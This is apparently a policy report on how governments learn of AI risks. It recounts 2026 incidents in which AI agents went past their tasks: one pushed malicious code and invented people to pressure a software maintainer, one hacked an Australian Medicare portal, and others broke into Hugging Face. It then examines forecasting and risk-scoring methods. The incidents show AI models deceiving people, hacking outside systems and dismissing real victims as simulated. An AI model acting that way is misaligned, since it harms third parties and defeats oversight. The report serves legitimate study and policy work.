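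### Tests at Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI had an incident of its own four days after OpenAI's admission. From 25 July, during a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks, some agents used their internet access against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI's *Incident Report* records no real-world harm, but the institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

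On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, then searched the records of all 122 runs. They told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and published their account on 4 August. The security team had caught the problem through general monitoring, three days after it began, because the institute had no live monitoring designed for these tests.

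The summer's incidents were probably not a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, because Hugging Face announced the first break-in before OpenAI did, and AISI has no product to sell. Some commentators had wondered whether they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

In this case AISI needed the warnings it had itself issued. It had published the March benchmark, and had reported in April on the agent that identified the institute and on 21 July on cheating in its cyber tests. It checked manually for cheating after the runs, which was too late to stop an agent.

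None of these findings described exactly what happened next. The benchmark measures whether an agent can break out of its environment, but the July agents did not need to, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had not told them what they must not do with that access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits, although some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

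AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already restricted agents' network access in all its other tests, and had left this safeguard out of its cyber tests to make them more realistic. Of the three cases, this is therefore the clearest example of people receiving a warning they could have acted on.

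The institute's response produced new evidence as well as tighter controls. AISI took two months to turn the incident into a test, and by 28 September it had found that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

On 23 October the institute published a closer analysis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test and examined how Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind most of the incident, reasoned about it. The model often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

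Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss a model's misbehaviour in a simulation because the model appeared to reason that nothing was real, since the model in July reasoned the same way about real people. In its accompanying post, AISI (2026) adds that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### The Australian health statistics portal

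Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

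It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute:

| Stage | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, or Services Australia by noticing the intrusion |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office and the institute | 9 days | Services Australia and other agencies |

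OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, by which time repairs were under way. The news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office, the institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents.

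In the email, OpenAI said that one of its models had found and used the flaw, and that the company had no evidence of access to personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which collects reporting by The Guardian and others, adds that the agent had also accessed three other systems, and that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and accepted that it should have handled its response better. White reported on 6 October, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had then apologised to a parliamentary committee.

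Australian officials had received plenty of warnings about AI and cybersecurity. In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors urged the Department of Home Affairs, in its submission *Horizon 2*, to address AI risks in the next stage of its cyber strategy. By late May 2026 the department had warned agencies that frontier AI was cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours. It told them to fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. An Australian intelligence agency then signed a joint international warning about AI-powered attacks, which Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) covered on 23 June. Officials did not know that an AI agent had broken into a government portal four days earlier.

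The joint warning gave sensible advice, which Cyber Daily lists as patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting what outsiders can reach and rehearsing for incidents. But these warnings mostly concerned criminals or hostile states that use AI. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, Australian guidance for government and large organisations, advises making a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious actors using AI and from the organisation's own use of it. The portal breach fell into neither category, because an American company's agent, working on an ordinary research task, attacked an agency that had no dealings with it.

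British research came closest to describing this. On 25 May, less than four weeks before the breach, the UK and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings, but AISI's results on test environments were already public. To use them as a warning, someone would have had to work out that a British finding about test environments also mattered to an Australian agency with a statistics website.

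That became much easier after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Any government could then have asked the company whether its agents had entered other systems. In Information Age's timeline, the first contact between OpenAI and Services Australia is the email of 10 September. OpenAI may not have known the answer before August, but an earlier question could have saved some of the 29 days that followed.

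### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of how the government had coped. Its *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, covered reporting rules, coordination between agencies, the duties of AI companies, the adequacy of existing law and the security of government systems. PM&C worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These partners knew the case well but were also helping to judge their own performance.

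The main finding of PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is that the government's processes for malicious cyber activity were well designed and well tested, but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider consequences early.

The emails show that Services Australia's staff handled OpenAI's message as a report of a software flaw. They did this reasonably well, checking the flaw, confirming it and beginning repairs, although nobody read the message for a day and a half. An AI agent attacking a government system on its own initiative was more unusual than the flaw itself, but a process for repairing flaws gives staff little reason to tell an AI institute or the prime minister's office about such an attack.

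The reviewers recommended closer information sharing between technical agencies, other agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. They also advised agencies responsible for other kinds of emergency to reassess their plans, because AI will change the likelihood and severity of those emergencies as well as cyber incidents. They endorsed the familiar basic security measures for government computer systems and wanted agencies to use AI more to defend them. The government had already ordered departments on 29 September to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

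The reviewers found OpenAI's cooperation constructive once it had made contact, but judged the timing and method of its first disclosure inadequate. They wanted the government to demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents. They also warned that more incidents were likely and that even the developers did not know the full extent of the risk.

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. The findings came out later, when PM&C published the full review. To build a closer relationship with developers, the review recommended that officials work with OpenAI's Australian taskforce, explore staff exchanges with AI companies, and encourage those companies to do research and safety work in Australia, where the government would have more leverage over them.

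Recommendation 3 is that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to support prompt reporting of incidents and near misses. One option is legal protection for those who report, modelled on existing rules that limit how the government may use what companies disclose about cyber incidents.

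Under recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consider changes to criminal law, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for making the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. But the threat of prosecution also gives companies a reason not to report incidents, particularly those the victim has not noticed. The protections in recommendation 4 give companies a reason to report, and officials will have to decide which incidents qualify for them.

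These recommendations are cautiously worded. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no reporting rule and set no start date. By accepting them, the government promised to consider a reporting duty, which it has not yet written.

A deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If Australia had already had a 72-hour rule like the one New York is about to introduce, and the rule had covered this incident with the clock starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The rule would not have helped during the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI may not have known there was anything to report.

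It is also uncertain whether the coming law will cover a similar case. Albanese described the breach as minor for personal privacy but still serious. Bot Mutiny notes that he did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws. This matters because the Hugging Face break-in had already fallen outside California's law.

### Possible, but how common?

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a threat pathway is possible. AISI's incident showed that an AI agent can deceive real people without being instructed to. Before July 2026 it was reasonable to doubt this, and AISI describes such deception as having been largely theoretical until recently.

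Case reports can also show where a warning stalled. In the Hugging Face case, it stalled inside OpenAI, when staff let the test continue. At AISI, an old decision about internet access remained in force after the models had changed. In Australia, OpenAI held the information for at least four weeks, and the information then took nine days to get from an inbox to the people who would understand what it meant. Each failure has a different remedy, which a simple count of three incidents would not have shown.

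These reports are a poor guide to how often agents behave this way. In AISI's exercise, 10 of the 122 runs involved actions beyond the task's limits. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a plausible range of 11% to 35% for Mythos 5's true rate in this test. The actual uncertainty is wider, because the runs were not independent: some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

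Anthropic has looked for similar events in a much larger set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 test records. After discovering the fourth in August, it searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Set beside AISI's result, the apparent rates differ enormously:

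| Records searched | Cases | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | 9 in 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's cyber tests with possible internet access | 3 in about 141,000 | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider collection of tests, training runs and logs | 4 in about 481 million | About 1 in 120 million |

All three figures concern Anthropic's models, and all are correct. AISI counted any action against outsiders that went beyond the task's limits, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions. AISI's agents also had a hard task and open internet access, whereas many of the 481 million records came from exercises in which an intrusion was barely possible. A government cannot use any row of the table to work out how often such incidents will happen in ordinary business use.

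Every row leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January 2026 but went undiscovered until August because the first scan missed the records that contained it. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Australian breach. Both companies were searching hard when they found these cases. A developer that did not search would have nothing to report, and would look the safest in a table of incidents by company.

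### Whether earlier action would have worked

If OpenAI's staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they might instead have repaired the message board, restarted the test a week later and met the same problem by another route, because the agents had learned in training to look for one. Stopping on that date would also have been too late for Services Australia, whose portal an agent had entered eight days earlier.

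Acting on the first signs in late May would have been early enough in both cases, but the same fix might not have worked for both. The agents in the cyber tests reached the internet without permission, so the obvious fix was a stronger barrier around the tests. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing internet research and needed to be online, so that barrier would not have stopped it.

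OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is plausible, and a good reason to use the same safeguards in internal tests. But an attack is easier to recognise after it has happened than while it is unfolding. Detection also has to lead to action. The company's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the test continued.

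The Australian warnings raise the same difficulty. In June 2024, national auditors found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", as GovTech Review reported in *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The auditors were worried about whether the agency could keep running after a major attack, which the portal breach did not test, so their finding was less prescient than it now looks. Even if the agency had made every improvement they wanted, an AI agent might still have found the flaw in the portal.

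### Judging warnings without hindsight

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who were told a particular outcome rated it as more likely, given the evidence beforehand, than participants who were told none. The bias persisted even when he asked them to ignore what they had been told. Readers who know what happened in July 2026 may likewise overestimate how predictable it was from the events of May and June.

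The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June saw an alert without knowing that a famous incident had begun. Whether they judged it badly depends partly on how many similar alerts led to no incident. If there were hundreds, stopping every test would have halted the work, but if there were only a handful, letting the test continue was much harder to defend. An account that works backwards from the break-in will include the alerts that preceded it but omit similar ones that led to nothing.

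Suppose, for illustration, that a serious escape is under way in 1% of tests, and that each warning sign is five times as likely in those tests as in others. The odds of an escape start at 1 to 99. One sign raises them to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%, so a team that stopped the test at that point would be wrong about 19 times in 20. Three unrelated signs raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56%.

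By early July, OpenAI had three signs: the observations in May, the alert in June and the outage. The signs were related because all three involved the same piece of software, so together they were weaker evidence than the invented example would suggest. Even so, the fairest criticism of the company is probably that it failed to connect them, rather than that someone made the wrong decision about one alert. If the people on call did not know about the May observations, they had much weaker evidence than the company as a whole.

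Hindsight can also make a reasonable choice look careless. Australia's AI Safety Institute published its study of interacting agents, which excluded failures by single agents, on 10 August. By then a single agent had entered a government portal, but nobody in the Australian government knew that, and OpenAI's record of the breach dates from around the same time. The omission is a reason to widen the institute's next study, but not evidence that officials ignored a warning.

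AISI's decision about internet access is harder to defend, even given only what the institute knew at the time. Its staff had themselves measured the models' growing abilities, had seen models break rules in the same kind of test, and used stricter controls elsewhere. They could have seen that a decision made for weaker models needed review, even without foreseeing that an agent would invent people.

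Such judgements would be fairer if staff who accept a risk kept a dated record of their reasons, how likely they think the harm is, and which test result would change their minds. An investigator could then compare the decision with what staff believed at the time. AISI, for example, might have written that open internet access was acceptable until a model could complete a simulated attack without help. Claude Mythos Preview did that in April, three months before the incident.

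## What expert judgement, scenarios and forecasts add

When a harm has never happened, such as an epidemic that someone started with help from AI, governments have to rely on people's judgement about what could happen. Officials scan for early signs, score imagined emergencies, survey experts and write scenarios.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. A team typically works through five steps:

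1. Agree on the question and how many years ahead to look.
2. Collect signals from many kinds of source, such as research papers, patents, court cases and online forums.
3. Group the signals that point to the same development.
4. Judge how much each development would matter and how soon, usually with outside experts.
5. Pass the important ones to someone who can study them or act, then start again.

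The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes an AISI study of more than 1,000 public connectors, which AI systems use to access outside tools. The study sorted the connectors into five levels by how much autonomy they give a model. Finance connectors that appeared between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly gave models more autonomy, including the power to trade or transfer assets. A financial regulator could have seen this shift before any AI agent had lost a customer's savings.

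Most signals never develop into threats, and a scanning team can't tell in advance which ones will. A long list of possible dangers also gives ministers no reason to spend money on one before another, so they need a way to rank the dangers.

### Scoring a reasonable worst case

Britain ranks possible emergencies in an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The department responsible for each risk first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variants. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this scenario must be based on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

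The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once. It looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two years ahead for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For an attack, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The resulting percentage determines the likelihood score:

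| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials score impact from 0 to 5 for each of seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services, then combine these into one overall score from 1 to 5. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results, and officials add a confidence rating. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

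Suppose officials put the chance of a cyber-attack that closes 20 hospitals at 3% over two years, which scores 3. If a new AI model makes attackers more capable and raises the chance to 6%, the score becomes 4. If later models raise it to 24%, the score is still 4, although the attack is now four times as likely. These bands are fine for comparing floods with terrorism, but they are too wide to track a danger that changes as new models are released.

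AI does not have its own place on the grid. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or prosperity, and covers 26 such risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing one already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced its break-in.

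Departments have to show how AI worsens the emergencies they are responsible for, so AI can raise the score for a cyber-attack. This works when AI helps a criminal, but less well for loss of control, which could be a sudden emergency without any human attacker.

Relying on precedent has already misled Britain once, and planners have even fewer precedents for AI than for pandemics. Before 2020, British planners had prepared mainly for influenza, which had caused earlier pandemics, and the Covid-19 inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

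### Sixty-four experts on five AI threats

Australia has no national risk assessment of this kind. In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors published a survey that applied the British method to AI in Australia, with a panel of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They considered five threats:

- *unreliable agent actions*, in which an AI agent fails at its task and causes harm, for example by inventing the results of a security check
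- *unauthorised agent actions*, in which an agent competently does something its user never intended
- *open-weight misuse*, in which someone removes a published model's safeguards
- *access to dangerous capabilities*, such as help with a biological weapon or an advanced cyber-attack
- *loss of control*, for example when a model copies itself or gets around containment

For each threat, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. Good Ancestors reported these results:

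| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least moderate harm is likely (55% or more) | Harm would be significant or worse | Harm would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | – |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

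The percentages are shares of the panel. In general, the experts thought the most likely threats would do less damage. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives the panel's overall estimates for its two priority threats. The experts put the chance that access to dangerous capabilities would cause at least moderate harm at 40–50%, with a likely toll of 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion. For loss of control, they put the chance at 10–20%. The article calls this "far from a remote chance", but it would be "highly unlikely" on the scale British intelligence analysts use.

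The article also compares loss of control with a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and ranks all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport. Differences in scoring methods weaken these comparisons. In the British method, the likelihood and impact scores describe the same event. The Australian experts estimated the chance of *moderate or worse* harm and then, separately, how bad the harm would be. If some of the cases they imagined would kill only a few dozen people, the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control must be lower than 10–20%.

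The time periods also differ, since Britain scores attacks over two years and the survey used five. If the danger were constant, a 40–50% chance over five years would equal about 18–24% over two (1 − 0.6^0.4 ≈ 0.18), which would lower the likelihood score for dangerous capabilities from 5 to 4. The top impact category has no upper limit. The survey's catastrophic category starts just above 1,000 deaths, and Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* describes the survey's death tolls as yearly, whereas the British register scores single events.

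The finding that safeguards were inadequate is more reliable because it concerns laws and agencies the experts could examine. The government's review of the Medicare breach later supported part of the finding.

Good Ancestors had also described something like that breach almost ten months before it happened. Its example of an unauthorised action was an agent that breaks into confidential databases while gathering market research. This shows that people could foresee this kind of event without any Australian cases to count. It does not confirm the experts' likelihood estimate, because the breach probably fell well short of "moderate" harm.

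### Asking a panel more than once

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds. They first answer alone and anonymously, then see how others on the panel reasoned and can revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that this process reveals real disagreement and limits the pressure to conform.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. The research group MIT FutureTech asked them to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was by 2030. According to MIT Sloan, the experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

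In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changed. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, all 24 were still above 5%, and five were above 10%, including cyber-attacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

These numbers are hard to take at face value. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't necessarily imply a figure that high, but people who consider dangers one at a time can easily give each a modest probability and end up with a combined probability they would reject. The definition of catastrophic is also very broad. It covers more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in losses, so an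 economic shock could qualify without killing anyone.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and everyone else put it at zero, the average would be 10%, a figure nobody believed. The study's overall severity score has the same problem. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is a weighted average that counts negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. A risk certain to do substantial harm (level 3) scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, though the two would call for very different responses.

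### Scenarios for 2030

A scenario is a detailed account of one plausible future. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on science, wrote five about AI in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It worked in four stages:

1. Choose the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. There were five: AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics.
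2. Describe two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense. This left 13, from which experts chose the five they found most varied and informative.
4. Write a narrative for each.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* set out the results. All five scenarios end in 2030, so nobody can yet judge them fully, but events have already caught up with parts of them:

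| 2023 scenario | What it described | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | In the late 2020s, open-source agents hijack data and computers to finish their tasks | Agents broke into outside systems in mid-2026, but they ran on closed models in developers' and evaluators' own exercises |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems replace workers in some sectors | Hiring has slowed in some exposed jobs, with little firm evidence that AI is the cause; leading systems are general, not narrow |
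| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, with widespread scams and cloned voices | Deepfakes featured in about half of the AI incidents recorded in 2025, but a few companies still dominate the frontier |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Evaluators cannot tell whether a very capable system is behaving differently because it recognises a test | AISI has found a few cases of models noticing a test and acting differently |
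| AI disappoints | In 2030, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision | By February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time |

The scenarios were better at describing how AI could cause trouble than at predicting when it would or whose AI it would be. An official who read the first scenario in 2023 would have known that agents might break into other people's computers to finish a task. But they might also have watched open-source developers and expected to have until the late 2020s to prepare.

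In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set of scenarios. The new set treats job losses and the use of AI as separate factors, bringing the total to six, and adds a more hopeful scenario. Expectations of AI progress had also risen considerably. In the slowest new scenario, Slow Burn, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, whereas AI in the slowest 2023 scenario needed constant help. The successor to the "knife edge" scenario scores 1 out of 5 for safety, down from 4.

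The new scenarios follow the same three paths as the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which independent experts wrote to inform governments. It says that AI progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* concludes that developers and policymakers need better risk management whichever path AI takes. An outlook this broad is hard to prove wrong, but it gives governments a reason not to plan for a single path.

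Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities, and no single scenario is likely to come true in full. If a scenario had six independent features, each with a 50% chance, all six would occur together less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶). Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but readers may think it more likely because the detail makes it more convincing. The number of bleak scenarios is also no guide to how likely bleak outcomes are. The 2023 scenarios exclude largely benign futures, since their purpose was to test policies against difficult ones.

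A government could, for example, use two scenarios to test a law that requires developers to report incidents. The law could work well in Augmented Growth, in which allied countries share safety standards. In Open Frontier, however, criminals have highly capable open-weight models, and developers cannot monitor how these are used. The government would learn from the test that it also needs reports from victims, which is useful to know even if neither scenario occurs.

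Scenarios also go out of date while people are writing them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, worked on its AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep revising them as the technology changed. The full report on the British scenarios of 2023 did not appear until April 2025.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts can be scored only if they state what will happen, by when and with what probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

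The UK government's 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, judged that AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, which on its scale means a 25–35% chance. If that meant by the end of 2025, the forecast was probably right, and at 30% it would earn a good Brier score of 0.09. But it was only narrowly right. In 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network without help. A minister who read "unlikely" as "not a concern for some years" would have been misled, even if the forecast was correct.

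The assessment was also right that open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. Other statements are impossible to score, such as the warning that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored AI forecasts more systematically, using a tournament it ran in 2022. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at 8.6%, while superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so the two forecasts score about 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. One question isn't enough to tell who forecasts better in general, but it does show that people with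 a strong forecasting record in other fields can still underestimate AI.

Longer-range forecasts have moved quickly in both directions. Before 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its dates later. Then, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his middle estimate for when a leading company would have an AI it would rather keep than all its human programmers. The estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change and somewhat greater confidence.

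On 10 November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts earlier. All of its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The main reason for the change was a new estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

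Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, and the group was right to publish its changes. But the revision cut more than a year from the time governments could expect to have for preparation, three months after the forecasters had said they were more confident. The November dates could change just as much, so a plan that works only if they are right is a poor one.

In 2021, Kokotajlo also wrote a year-by-year account of what AI might look like by 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published in 2025, it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. This is an informal verdict from a collaborator, and people remember one successful scenario more readily than many failed ones.

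### Why a larger panel may not help

Good Ancestors wants Australia to pass an AI law, and people who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Choosing a more neutral panel is hard. The UK government warned in 2023 that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts usually could not see inside the leading systems. Its interviewees' dates for human-level AI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

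How a question is asked also affects the answers. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of volunteers, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People had anchored on a number they knew was irrelevant. An expert with no data on AI catastrophes may similarly anchor on the answer categories on the form, or on the rest of the panel's answers in the second round of a Delphi study.

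Experts also rely on the same sources. The new British scenarios cite both the 2026 International AI Safety Report and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, so the scenarios' agreement with the report is not independent confirmation. If METR's figures were misleading, many experts would be wrong in the same direction.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* experts' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average answer is only as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

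*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, an invented but moderate figure, 64 experts give about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and 272 experts give about as much as 3.3. A government would learn more by adding a few people who use different evidence, such as insurers, police officers or hospital managers, than by adding hundreds of similar experts.

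### Why governments should use these methods anyway

A government that declines to estimate a risk still decides how much to prepare for it. If loss of control has no entry in a risk register, departments have little reason to write an emergency plan for it, just as if officials had judged its likelihood negligible. Critics can at least examine and dispute a rough estimate. For example, the mismatched time periods in the Australian survey are easy to find and correct because its questions and scales are published.

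A safety body can also use disagreement among experts to decide what to measure next. More than half of the Australian panel thought loss of control would be catastrophic, but few thought it likely to cause even moderate harm within five years. Two experts might differ because one doubts that models will be able to evade control and the other doubts that they will try. AISI can test models for both the ability and the tendency to evade control.

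Repeating a survey would make it more useful. The 64 Australian experts answered before the incidents of 2026. If the same people answered the same questions every six months, and also made a few short-term forecasts that could be scored, the government could see whose forecasts had been right so far and how much each new incident had changed their views.

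## Why it is hard to watch the present and the future at once

Suppose that, in the extortion example, AI models can now complete hacking tasks twice as long as they could a year ago, but the police still record 40 successful attacks a year on councils, hospitals and schools. The staff who test models want ministers to prepare for a wave of attacks, while the staff who count attacks see no sign of one. Both groups may have measured correctly, so a national AI safety body has to work out why the results differ.

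### When tests and crime figures disagree

There are at least three possible explanations. Gangs may be slow to adopt the new models. Defences may have improved as fast as the attacks. Or attacks may have risen already, with reports arriving late. In the threat model, each explanation changes a different part of one calculation:

recorded attacks = groups × attempts per group × success rate × share reported so far

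With invented figures, all three produce the same total:

| Explanation | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Share reported so far | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 200 | 10 | 2% | 100% | 40 |
| Better defences | 200 | 15 | 1.33% | 100% | 40 |
| Late reports | 200 | 10 | 4% | 50% | 40 |

If reports are late, 80 public bodies have lost money, not 40, and half of them are missing from the figures.

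The explanations also predict different things. If gangs are slow to adopt AI, investigators should find few traces of it on seized computers. The figures should stay flat for a while and then rise, perhaps quickly, because one criminal can build a model into a tool and sell that tool to other gangs. If defences have improved, security logs should show more failed attempts, losses should shift towards organisations that have not updated their systems, and the total will stay flat only as long as defenders keep up.

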